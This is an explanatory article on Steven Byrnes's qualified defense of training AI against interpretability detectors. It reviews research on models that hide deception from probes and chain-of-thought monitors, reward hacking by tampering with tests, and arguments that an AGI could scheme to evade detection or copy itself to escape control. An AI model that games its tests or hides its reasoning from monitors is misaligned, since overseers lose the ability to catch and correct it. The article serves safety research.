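# Steven Byrnes's Defense of Interpretability-in-the-Loop Training for Brain-Like AGI

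## What is interpretability-in-the-loop training, and why is it usually rejected?

Interpretability-in-the-loop training uses measurements of an AI system's internal states to help determine how training changes the system. For example, a developer might build a tool that estimates, from the numbers inside a model, whether the model is about to deceive someone, and then penalize the model whenever the estimate is high. AI safety researchers usually reject the idea because a model penalized this way can remain as deceptive as before while becoming harder to catch. In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI with brain-like learning algorithms, published a qualified defense of it, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He agrees with the critics about today's language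 models but defends the technique for brain-like AGI.

### Some machine-learning background

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are neural networks. When a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, which become the input to the next layer. If a model represents the fact that a user is angry, or that a test is easy to cheat on, that representation is somewhere in the activations, but nobody designed it and researchers can't simply read it from the numbers.

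Training consists of changing the weights. The developer defines a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on an example. A computer then works out the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, each update is

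θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and a training run repeats it a great many times. The update contains no information about what the developer had in mind. If two different changes to the weights lower the loss equally, nothing in the formula favors the one the developer would have preferred. Most of the trouble with detectors comes from this.

Reinforcement learning handles the common case where nobody can write down the right answer but somebody can score an attempt. The model tries something, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. For example, a coding model might earn its reward when its program passes a set of tests. It might also earn the reward by tampering with the tests, a kind of exploit that researchers call reward hacking.

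Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing. Their simplest tool is the probe, usually a linear classifier. To build one that detects deception, a researcher records a model's activations while it lies and while it answers honestly, then fits a list of coefficients w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the activations h from the lies and low for the others. The probe can then score any new activations for deception with very little compute.

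Models that reason before they answer also leave a plain-language record, the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in current language models, any long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through this text, because the text is the model's working memory. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the text much as it treats activations, because the reward depends only on the final answer. The reasoning is not directly trained to look good, so it can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. A monitor, typically another language model, can read the text and flag them.

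### What counts as a detector

Byrnes defines interpretability-in-the-loop training as running a learning algorithm that involves an inscrutable trained model, with an interpretability system feeding into the loss or reward function. In the simplest version, the interpretability system is a detector that produces a score D(h), and the developer gives that score a weight λ. The loss then becomes L(task) + λD(h), or, in reinforcement learning, the reward becomes R(task) − λD(h).

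A commenter asked Byrnes what distinguishes an "interpretability" system from any other system. He answered that he was making no claim about what the system is, as long as it takes in activations and outputs one or more numbers. It could be a linear probe, or a team of human researchers who pause the model after every forward pass (one run of the input through the network), study the activations for a week, and return a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly they represent scheming. He conceded that training this way would take "a zillion years". He also granted that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with one extra output.

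The definition is very broad because even a much better detector raises the same question as a probe. Experts who spent a week on each training step would be far better detectors than any probe, but once their score enters the loss, we still have to ask whether training will change what they are looking at.

### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the standard statement of the problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He writes in item 27, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He means that a developer who optimizes against a detector of unaligned thoughts is optimizing partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

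The reasoning is that once the developer adds the detector's score to the loss, the loss can fall in two ways. The model can stop having the bad thought, or it can keep having it in a form that the detector scores low. The loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so gradient descent will move toward whichever is easier to reach.

Training against a linear probe leaves a model a lot of room to hide deception from the probe. The gradient of the probe's score, w·h + b, with respect to the activations h is w, so the penalty pushes the activations along a single direction. In a layer with 4,000 activations, there are 3,999 other independent directions along which the activations can vary without changing the score, and the same information may fit into some of them. If deception helps the model do well on its task, giving it up would hurt the model's performance, whereas encoding it in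 directions the probe doesn't measure may not.

Yudkowsky's "partly" means that training against a detector produces some real improvement and some concealment, in proportions he doesn't specify. Two neighboring items explain why he thinks even a little concealment is serious. He observes in item 26 that knowing a system is planning something terrible does not tell anyone how to build one that isn't, which makes it tempting to train on the detector's output. He argues in item 31 that a sufficiently aware AI can choose its visible behavior to mislead developers, so they cannot fall back on watching what it does.

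The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a prohibition in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). He says developers should train an AI only on its output, never on the method that produced the output or on what their analysis technique reveals about that method. His main reason is that developers rely on the technique to find out when something is wrong. Item 27 leaves this problem implicit. A low deception score is evidence of honesty before a model is trained against the probe. Afterwards, training would have produced a low score whether or not the model became honest, so even if the training worked perfectly, the developer could no longer use the probe to confirm it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the same worry in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), where he writes that critics often expect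 such training to be fragile or fail, and to break the tools for auditing models in the process.

Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model in any way as some pressure toward concealment. He includes even repairing a faulty training task after the monitor catches a model exploiting it, since developers repair only the faults that the monitor catches. He admits that avoiding all such pressure is "really, really hard". The rule then looks more like a limit on pressure than a ban, and the useful question is how much pressure a given monitor can withstand.

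### OpenAI's experiment

Mowshowitz's essay was prompted by an OpenAI study that is still the most natural evidence to cite. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first monitored a frontier model during its reinforcement learning on coding tasks, without using the monitor's verdicts in the reward. The model had found two hacks that worked in nearly every task, which were ending the program before all the tests had run and making the tests skip themselves. A monitor built from GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought along with the actions, but 60% when it could see only actions and outputs. The model often stated its intentions openly in its chain of thought, even writing "Let's hack".

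Because the monitor's signal was so good, the researchers tried training on it, using a separate, non-frontier model. They built tasks in which cheating was easy to do and to detect. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's edits. This measured misbehavior without relying on the monitor.

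A baseline model, rewarded only for passing the tests, cheated more and more as training went on. The monitor, which in this experiment read only the chain of thought, caught nearly all of the cheating from about halfway through the run. A second model was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Its written reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to near zero. This continued but undetected misbehavior is called obfuscation.

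Both effects Yudkowsky described appeared in one training run. Early in training, the penalty was a plain improvement. The researchers also used the monitor to filter answers, letting each model attempt a problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. From roughly a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose quickly among the accepted answers of the model trained against the monitor, while it stayed low among the baseline's. The filter also had a drawback, since midway through training the baseline often could not produce an acceptable answer in 32 tries.

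Baker and colleagues argue that developers usually could not tell when to stop training against the monitor to avoid obfuscation. They could see when obfuscation began in their own experiments only because they had designed tasks with an independent measure of cheating, and most real work has no such measure. They therefore recommend applying no direct training pressure to the chain of thought and accepting somewhat worse or more expensive models in return, which they call a "monitorability tax".

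I think this study shows convincingly that the feared failure can happen within a single training run, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the failure would occur with other detectors. The hacks were simple, and the monitor could not see the actions that would have revealed them. The monitor also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test Mowshowitz's assertion that a monitor which developers keep updating would fail in essentially the same way. And the monitor read text rather than activations, so the study is closely related to interpretability-in-the-loop training in Byrnes's sense but not quite an instance of it.

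Obfuscation may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports an experiment on a customer-support model that had learned from documents to deny product defects while making its strategy less legible. It had learned this without any pressure on its chain of thought. At first, a monitor caught 39.5% of the model's deceptive responses. Further training for monitorability made the model disclose defects more often and helped the monitor catch a larger share of the remaining deceptive responses.

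Laboratories have found it hard to keep the reward away from the chain of thought, even when they intend to. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It said that the error had also affected two earlier models and that it was uncertain how much this had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. OpenAI found a similar fault in its training runs. The safety group Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but noted that the evidence could miss a subtle effect.

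### What Byrnes accepts and what he defends

Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted Byrnes's post by publishing a plan to do something close to what Mowshowitz forbids. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes breaking down what a model would learn from each training example into labeled parts, then choosing which parts the model learns. In its example, a model trains on arithmetic worked out in pirate-speak, and the developer has it learn the arithmetic without the pirate-speak. Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, but reports that modified methods have worked in its experiments. It also says developers could train with one set of interpretability techniques and hold back another for testing, in response to the worry that they would lose their means of checking the model.

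A LessWrong user asked whether this was the Most Forbidden Technique under another name, and whether Goodfire was managing the risk. Byrnes replied on February 6, 2026 that he had no opinion on Goodfire, "or even on LLMs more broadly". On the more general question that interested him, he wrote that some ways of connecting a detector to a reward function make matters worse, others might be very helpful, and the field lacks a theory for telling them apart. He then expanded the part of the comment unrelated to Goodfire into the post.

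Byrnes calls the argument of Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz "100% right" and says that straightforward interpretability-in-the-loop training of language models is almost definitely a very bad idea. He allows one exception, which he considers a long shot. Interpretability might someday become adversarially robust, meaning that researchers understand a model so well that their tools can detect any problematic thought, even when training pushes the model to hide it.

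Byrnes argues that at least one brain-like version of the training avoids this particular failure, because such a system learns beliefs and desires by separate rules. He adds that this version might fail for other reasons, and in a footnote dated February 13 he conceded that his first account of the protection had been too simple. He does not rule out that the whole approach is unworkable, and claims only that it is a "not-obviously-doomed research direction" that deserves more study. He thinks such training is possible because of human compassion, which he takes to be a case of a reward function responding to what a person believes about a friend, even when the friend is far away.

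## Why does Byrnes want a reward function that reads thoughts?

Byrnes came to the idea through neuroscience rather than through work on probes. A physicist by training, he taught himself neuroscience largely to understand how a brain's built-in drives can make people care about each other, a question that had puzzled him since 2019. He sketched an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He wants the answer because he thinks engineers may someday build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as brains do, and that by default it would not care about anyone. By AGI he means AI that can do things like invent technologies and carry out complex projects.

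Byrnes worries mainly about a future kind of AI, not today's language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people, and pick up ordinary human restraint in the process. But humanity invented science and industry with nobody to imitate. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do the same would have to search for actions that achieve its goals, and algorithms designed for that search will use any means available unless programmers find a way to prevent it. He expects such AI to come from a new paradigm, as he also argued in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). A commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language-model training. Byrnes can accept some of this, because he thinks his warnings would apply equally to language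 models that got their competence mostly from reinforcement learning.

### The brain as a reinforcement learner

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns everything it knows during a person's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that the genes specify. It contains the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, so it roughly serves as the reward function.

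He expects brain-like AGI to be a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the system has a world-model, which learns by predicting sensory input and can be used to work out what a plan would lead to. The actor proposes plans and the critic scores them. Byrnes calls the brain's version of this score valence. The critic learns to anticipate reward, and the textbook rule for this, temporal difference learning, is

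V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the critic's score for a situation s, r is the reward that follows, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number just below one that discounts later rewards. The bracket measures how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much the critic's score changes in response. If α is zero, the score doesn't change, however wrong the prediction was.

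The critic evaluates a plan before the agent acts on it, but the reward arrives only afterwards, so the two can differ. An addictive drug would produce plenty of reward, yet many people avoid it because the prospect of addiction has negative valence for them. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant and so brings their rewards into line with what they already want. An AGI could likewise act on desires its programmers never intended, possibly before any corrective reward arrived.

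### Why rewarding good behavior may not produce good motives

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Examples include a game score and the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, in which a second model learns from labeled examples of good and bad answers and then scores the chatbot's text. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that all such rewards would eventually make a brain-like AGI scheme, meaning it would act cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm.

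Suppose developers penalize lying. They can only penalize the lies they catch, so the AI receives the same signals as it would if the penalty were for getting caught. Some of its lies will go unnoticed and lead to reward. "Don't lie unless you can get away with it" then fits the AI's experience better than "don't lie", so training pushes the critic toward the rule with the exception. A preference for simple rules won't prevent this, since existing algorithms can learn exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

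Byrnes then expects the AI to generalize from small undetected violations to large ones. In his usual example, it wants to secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal. If the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, for instance, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters.

Developers could stage fake opportunities to misbehave, called honeypots, and punish the AI for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The punishments teach the prisoner which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave. If a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open, nobody would expect him to wait for the police.

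The hardest objection for Byrnes comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter alongside the AI being trained. Byrnes takes this to mean using AI assistants to catch sneaky behavior. He concedes that they might keep a comparably powerful AI from moving very far from minor to serious misconduct. But he says they would still miss things, so the AI would still learn to want to break rules undetected. A commenter replied that the assistants only need to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them, and that Byrnes was assuming the overseers would make mistakes but the AI wouldn't.

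Byrnes answered that his claim is about what the AI would want, whether or not it ever got the chance to act on it. A small child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure may sincerely want to go to outer space. It's easy to keep him off rockets, but preventing the wish itself would mean policing every hill and tree he might climb. The analogy makes it plausible that a few rewarded violations could give an AI a dangerous desire. It doesn't show that they would outweigh a much larger number of punished ones, and Byrnes admits that his basic argument isn't airtight. He calls behaviorist rewards "doomed", which seems too strong when his argument depends so much on how an algorithm that hasn't been invented would generalize.

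Another commenter objected that an AI that can learn to fake good behavior might also learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity a thought-reading reward detects. Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity rewards are not behaviorist, and he thinks they make alignment harder. He therefore needs a particular kind of thought-reading reward, one that stays effective as the learner gets smarter, and he thinks most people are born with one.

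### From a spider in view to a friend far away

People can get a reward just by thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who realizes that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment, and immediately feels good. Since only a belief has changed, he concludes that the brain's reward function must respond to activity inside the learned world-model. He says compassion for a distant friend works the same way, and he calls that kind of reward Sympathy Reward.

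It's hard to see how a reward function could read thoughts. The genes specify the reward function before the world-model exists, and the cortex stores what it learns as unlabeled patterns, so no gene can pick out in advance the neurons that will represent a particular friend being in pain. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and he uses spiders to show how a brain might get around it.

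A big spider is dangerous whether someone sees it or can't see it but has good reason to believe it is nearby, so evolution would ideally make both situations unpleasant. The genes can build a crude visual detector for the spider in view, but no innate circuit can directly recognize the belief. The only thing that helps is that thinking about a hidden spider involves many of the same concepts as seeing one.

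If only the critic can use that overlap, the hidden spider seems bad at first because it resembles the visible one. But no negative reward follows, so the critic corrects its prediction and soon learns to tell the two situations apart. The person could then feel better just by closing their eyes. Byrnes concludes that the generalization has to happen "upstream" of the reward signal. If a learned system connects the thought of a spider to the innate reaction, the thought produces real negative reward, and the critic has no error to correct.

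### A detector that stops learning

Byrnes calls that learned system a short-term predictor. It takes world-model activity as input, predicts what an innate circuit will signal, and uses the actual signal to correct its later predictions. Its output can also trigger the innate reaction by itself, which makes it a detector in Byrnes's broad sense.

The brain's ability to detect people starts with rough, innate brainstem circuits that respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. A predictor learns which thoughts accompany these circuits' signal and becomes a person-detector. But it could go wrong in the same way as the critic. When someone thinks about an absent friend, the senses detect nobody, so a predictor that always learned from its errors would learn to ignore such thoughts.

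In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes proposes that the learning pauses. If y is the signal from the innate circuits and f(h) is the detector's output for world-model activity h, the correction is proportional to

α · (y − f(h)), where α = 0 unless a person is present to the senses

When someone thinks about the absent friend, y is zero and f(h) is high, so the error is large. But α is zero, so the detector doesn't change. It keeps running and can keep triggering reward.

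Taken literally, this rule means the detector learns only in the presence of people, so it never gets a counterexample and might end up responding to everything. Byrnes calls the account oversimplified, and his 2024 discussion of spiders suggests a fix. In that version, the predictor learns whenever a person is attending to what they see, and stops while they imagine or remember. The detector would then get a counterexample when someone looks attentively at an empty room, but not when they daydream about a friend.

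Sympathy also requires some estimate of how the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that another predictor learns to recognize pleasure and displeasure from a person's own experience, and learns only while they attend to their own body. When the person-detector fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily state. The feeling represented in the world-model at that moment is then how the other person seems to feel, and the predictor passes it on. The Steering Subsystem adjusts the result for whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and for how much seems to be at stake:

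reward ≈ (friend + or enemy −) × (importance) × (how the other person seems to feel)

With a friend, this gives Sympathy Reward. With an enemy the sign flips, and the same circuit produces spite and pleasure at their misfortune.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment, "Omega hates aliens", to show what the pause achieves. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would save 100,000 people from HIV but put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, until on day 10 the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out if he pressed it.

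An AGI with a behaviorist reward function gets a similar series of offers during training, starting with minor violations that nobody notices. Each violation is rewarded, so the AGI comes to want the next. Byrnes says he differs because harming the aliens has a consequence for him, since thinking about their suffering causes pain as real as stubbing a toe. The pain doesn't fade with repetition, because his person-detector was trained on people who were physically present and doesn't update on aliens he never meets. The case illustrates the mechanism well, but it's weak evidence that brains contain it, since any theory of stable moral feeling would predict the same refusal. Real sympathy is also less dependable than the case suggests, because people can avoid triggering it.

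### How much of this is established neuroscience?

Byrnes calls the innate sensory circuits, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the control of learning through attention and the way the brain reads out other people's feelings. He considers the compassion circuit much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. These are one researcher's judgments, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and his example of compassion depends most on the parts he is least sure of.

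The biological details are also missing. Byrnes guesses that the signal for thinking about another person comes from a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, but says he has no particular insight into where it is. The pause in learning might come from an error signal set to zero or from a separate chemical signal such as acetylcholine, but he doesn't know which. He suggests that experimenters find one of the innate circuits, such as the face detector, trace where its outputs go, and study those targets one by one. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help too.

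Experiments on rats give him limited support. In one study he cites, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly toward. He acknowledges that his circuit isn't needed to explain such results, because a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. A reward triggered by a squeak wouldn't show that reward can depend on a belief.

A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* doubted that the brain has any such system for minds. The commenter could imagine one for spatial tasks, where the brain might reward moving an object it tracks in a three-dimensional model, but not for anything as complicated as caring about others' mental states. In Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem can only pick up feelings that correspond to its own innate signals, such as pleasure or arousal. It can't detect that a friend is looking at a saxophone,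 because it has no concept of saxophones. The proposal is more plausible because it requires less than the commenter's objection suggests, but the commenter is right that nobody has found the circuit.

### Does empathy need a special circuit?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, thinks the basic capacity for empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that a brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to learn a model that predicts reward from its representations of the world. An efficient world-model will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, since storing every concept twice would be wasteful. The reward model then generalizes from one to the other, and another person's pain seems bad. Millidge's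 theory predicts more empathy toward those who resemble us, and some empathy in nearly all mammals. He cites rats that won't pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that brains are good at telling similar things apart. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta, because any good feeling that carries over disappears with the first bite. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the expected reward never comes, so the reward model corrects itself. Byrnes grants that the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others is real and lasting, and his own proposed circuit uses it, but he denies that the overlap alone can keep anyone motivated.

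Byrnes and Millidge disagree less than their titles suggest. When Byrnes made the same objection under Millidge's post, using chocolate as the example, Millidge agreed that such unlearning happens a lot and said that people do lose empathy with age and experience. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, the brain may send the prediction error to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supplies a reward accordingly. This would be a special mechanism for keeping empathy from being unlearned, so the two mostly disagree about how that mechanism works.

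Learning may still contribute more to concern for others than Byrnes allows. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* proposes that people can learn to associate another person's happiness with their own reward. The study ran four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. According to a summary by USC Dornsife, the researchers' college, participants came to care more about someone whose joy had been linked to their own gain, and the subtle effect lasted after the rewards stopped. On Byrnes's account, a feeling that no longer predicts reward should fade quickly. But the participants were adults who presumably already had ordinary sympathy, so the result can't show that learning would produce concern for others in a mind that started without any.

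The dispute matters for AI design because it affects how much developers would have to build. If Millidge is right, an AGI that represents people much as it represents itself might develop some concern for them without being designed to, though he expects strong optimization to remove that concern unless developers reinforce it. If Byrnes is right, the concern would disappear early in training unless developers had built in something like the person-detector, including the rule for when the detector stops learning.

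## How does separating beliefs from desires protect the detector, and where does the protection end?

Suppose developers gave an AGI something like the person-detector, but one that responded to deception instead of suffering, and they subtracted the detector's output from the reward. The standard objection would still seem to apply, since the system could learn to deceive without triggering the detector. Byrnes replies that in a brain-like system, the detector reads a different part from the one that reward trains.

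### Two learning rules

People can expect rain while wanting sunshine. Byrnes thinks the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In the introduction to his *Valence* series (2023), he gives the example of a ball. Seeing it land without bouncing changes a person's beliefs, so they won't expect a bounce next time, whereas dropping it on their foot changes their desires, so they won't want to do it again.

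Let h stand for the activity in the world-model, which the detector reads. The system then has two sets of weights, each with its own job:

- the world-model's weights change to reduce the error in predicting sensory input
- the critic's weights change to reduce the error in predicting reward, where reward = R(task) − λD(h)

The detector's score D(h) appears only in the second rule. A high score lowers the valence of the thought that caused it. Byrnes says that a thought with negative valence tends to be discarded and the brain looks for another, much as a bacterium turns in a random direction when its current path is bad. The detector therefore influences which thoughts last, but it doesn't directly change how the world-model represents them.

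A network trained end to end has no such division. If its loss is L(task) + λD(h), and its weights θ produce the activations h, the detector contributes this to the gradient:

λ · (∂D/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The first derivative gives the change in activations that would lower the detector's score, and the second gives the change in weights that would produce it. Gradient descent works backwards through the detector and changes the activations that the detector reads. Neither of the brain-like system's learning rules contains the product of these two derivatives, so "the loop doesn't close," as Byrnes puts it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

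The protection depends on keeping the learning rules separate. If an engineer let the critic's errors adjust the world-model's weights as well as the critic's, reward would again shape the representations that the detector reads.

Not everyone agrees that brains keep beliefs and desires apart. Active inference, an influential theory in neuroscience, treats preferences as a kind of prediction that the brain acts to make true. Byrnes calls this "nonsense" and appeals to common sense. People can tell a wish from a forecast, but that doesn't show how neurons store either one. The dispute matters more for Byrnes's use of human compassion as evidence that the approach can work than for designing an AGI, since engineers could separate beliefs from desires even if evolution didn't.

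### A small example

Byrnes suggests, as an oversimplified model, that valence is a linear function of beliefs. *Valence & Normativity* (2023) gives the example of thinking about a teddy bear on your bed. The thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of how you feel about that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on your bed, and the weights depend on what you pay attention to.

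The thought of an enemy's defeat is one apparent exception, because someone may love that thought while disliking the enemy it includes. In a June 2026 revision, Byrnes says that only the critic's learned guess is roughly linear, and that innate drives can override it. A detector wired into the reward function would act on the critic as those drives do, and the critic would learn to predict its output.

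Byrnes gives no numbers, so the following example is an illustration of his model and not part of it. Describe each plan by three features, x = (task done, deception the detector reads, deception it misses). The critic's score is w·x. Doing the task honestly earns 2 and doing it deceptively earns 3, but the detector subtracts 5 if it fires. For a plan that ends as soon as the reward arrives, the temporal difference rule becomes

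w ← w + α (r − w·x) x

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.2 and the critic's weights start at (2, 0, 0), as they might after the system has done only honest work. The critic gives the detectable deceptive plan, (1, 1, 0), a score of 2. The system tries the plan and receives 3 − 5 = −2, so the error is −4. The rule subtracts 0.8 from the weight of each feature in the plan, which leaves (1.2, −0.8, 0). The honest plan now scores 1.2 and the detectable deceptive plan scores 0.4.

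Honesty lost points too, because both plans include doing the task and one bad outcome isn't enough to identify which feature caused it. With more experience of both plans, the weights settle at (2, −4, 0).

| Plan | Features | Reward | Score at start | Score after one update | Score after learning the first two plans | Score after learning all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
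| Detected deception | (1, 1, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| Undetected deception | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |

The features stay the same throughout, so the detectable plan is still (1, 1, 0) and the detector can still read its second entry. In an end-to-end network, training could have lowered the loss by moving the deception from the second entry to the third, where the detector wouldn't register it.

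### The correction of 13 February

The last row of the table is a problem for Byrnes. Once the critic has learned about the first two plans, it scores undetected deception at 2, the same as honesty. If the system happens to try undetected deception, the reward is 3. Fitting the critic to all three plans then gives weights of (2, −4, 1), so undetected deception scores 3 and honesty scores 2.

A week after publishing the February post, Byrnes added a footnote about this kind of case and thanked Rhys Gould for discussing it with him. He had written that the detector creates no gradient that directly undermines its own faithfulness, and in the footnote he calls that "a bit oversimplified". If the world-model already contains a plan to deceive without triggering the alarm, and the system stumbles on it, reward will make the system repeat it.

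The system might also learn undetected deception gradually, since a plan that hides only part of its deception may earn some reward. In the example, if the detector picks up a fraction d of the deception, the plan earns 3 − 5d, which is more than honesty earns when d is below 0.2. The critic gives better-concealed plans higher scores even before its training includes a successful deception. With weights of (2, −4, 0), it scores a plan 0 if half the deception is detectable and 2 if none is.

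A narrower claim still holds, that reward doesn't directly create the undetected plan. Reward can only select among thoughts that the world-model already produces, and the world-model's concepts have to keep predicting what the system sees and hears. The gradient in an end-to-end network isn't limited in this way and can build a hidden representation that the network has never used before. Byrnes still considers the brain-like setup "much less obviously doomed" for this reason.

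I think the difference is real, but its practical value depends on how many undetected plans the world-model already contains. A capable world-model learns whatever helps it predict, which could include the detector's blind spots. An AGI might discover them by reading about its own design or noticing which of its thoughts go unpunished. Reward would then favor plans that used this knowledge, even though reward didn't create it.

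The example is too pessimistic in assuming that the two kinds of deception have nothing in common. Suppose they share a fourth feature, the intention to mislead someone. When the critic learns that detected deception is bad, it splits the penalty, assigning −2 to the shared intention and −2 to the detectable form. Undetected deception then starts with a score of 0, well below honesty, so the system is less likely to try it.

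But this protection wears off if the system tries the plan and keeps earning 3, just as the critic in Byrnes's spider example learns that closing one's eyes makes the danger seem to go away. The protection lasts only if the detector responds to the new kind of deception, so that the system actually receives the penalty.

### How desires get into beliefs

Even if reward never adjusts the world-model directly, it can do so indirectly through what the system chooses to observe and how it forms concepts, as Byrnes describes in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023).

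Byrnes starts with a case where the separation works. Nobody spends all day opening their wallet expecting to find it full of cash. However much a person wants the money to be there, seeing an empty wallet corrects the belief.

But people choose much of the evidence they see. Suppose someone wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about what they are doing. Their world-model then learns from those stories in the ordinary way, and they come to sincerely believe it. Valence influenced the belief only through the choice of what to read.

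The same thing happens inside a person's head. Someone working out how to open a coconut keeps the appealing thought of the open coconut in mind while searching for steps that lead there, and that appeal keeps the search going. Looking for flaws in one's own design means keeping the thought "and then it fails" in mind, which is unpleasant, so people tend to stop early. Companies get around this by giving the job to a separate team that wants to find flaws.

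Motivated reasoning is weaker where mistakes quickly have bad consequences. Byrnes notes that few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. Motivated reasoning is stronger in politics, where a false belief usually does the believer no harm. An AGI's beliefs about its own honesty could be more like political beliefs. If it came to see a deceptive plan as harmless, and the detector stopped firing as a result, the mistake would bring it more reward.

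The second route starts with people's ability to feel their own valence. Byrnes thinks the brain sends a copy of the valence signal to the world-model as a sensory input, like hunger, balance and pain. The world-model learns to predict this signal and uses it when sorting things into concepts. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is therefore likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion, because to them it doesn't seem like one.

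If an AGI came to like certain misleading statements, it might start to group them with tact instead of with lying, and a deception detector fitted to the old concept of lying could miss them. The detector would then be indirectly changing the concepts it reads, because it changes the reward, the reward changes valence, and valence changes those concepts. This is much less direct than gradient descent through the detector, since the world-model would be learning to predict its inputs and any harm to the detector would be a side effect.

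Byrnes doubts that designers can remove these effects. Some evolutionary psychologists explain self-serving beliefs as a special adaptation, since it's easier to convince others of something you believe yourself. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation, but that the basic problem comes from letting a mind direct its own thinking. An AI that can choose what to think about and learn from will be vulnerable to motivated reasoning, and he doesn't expect an AI without that ability to do innovative science.

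Byrnes expects a sufficiently smart AGI to notice its biases and learn habits that correct them, because accurate beliefs are useful. Those habits would help its beliefs stay accurate, but they wouldn't necessarily keep the detector working.

### Looking away from suffering

Human sympathy shows how these problems might look in practice. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone's suffering:

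- A person may not be thinking about the sufferer at all.
- They may think about the sufferer without seeing them as a person, for instance by focusing on a deformity instead of the face.
- They may see the sufferer as an enemy.
- They may see the sufferer as unimportant.
- They may believe that the sufferer is doing fine.

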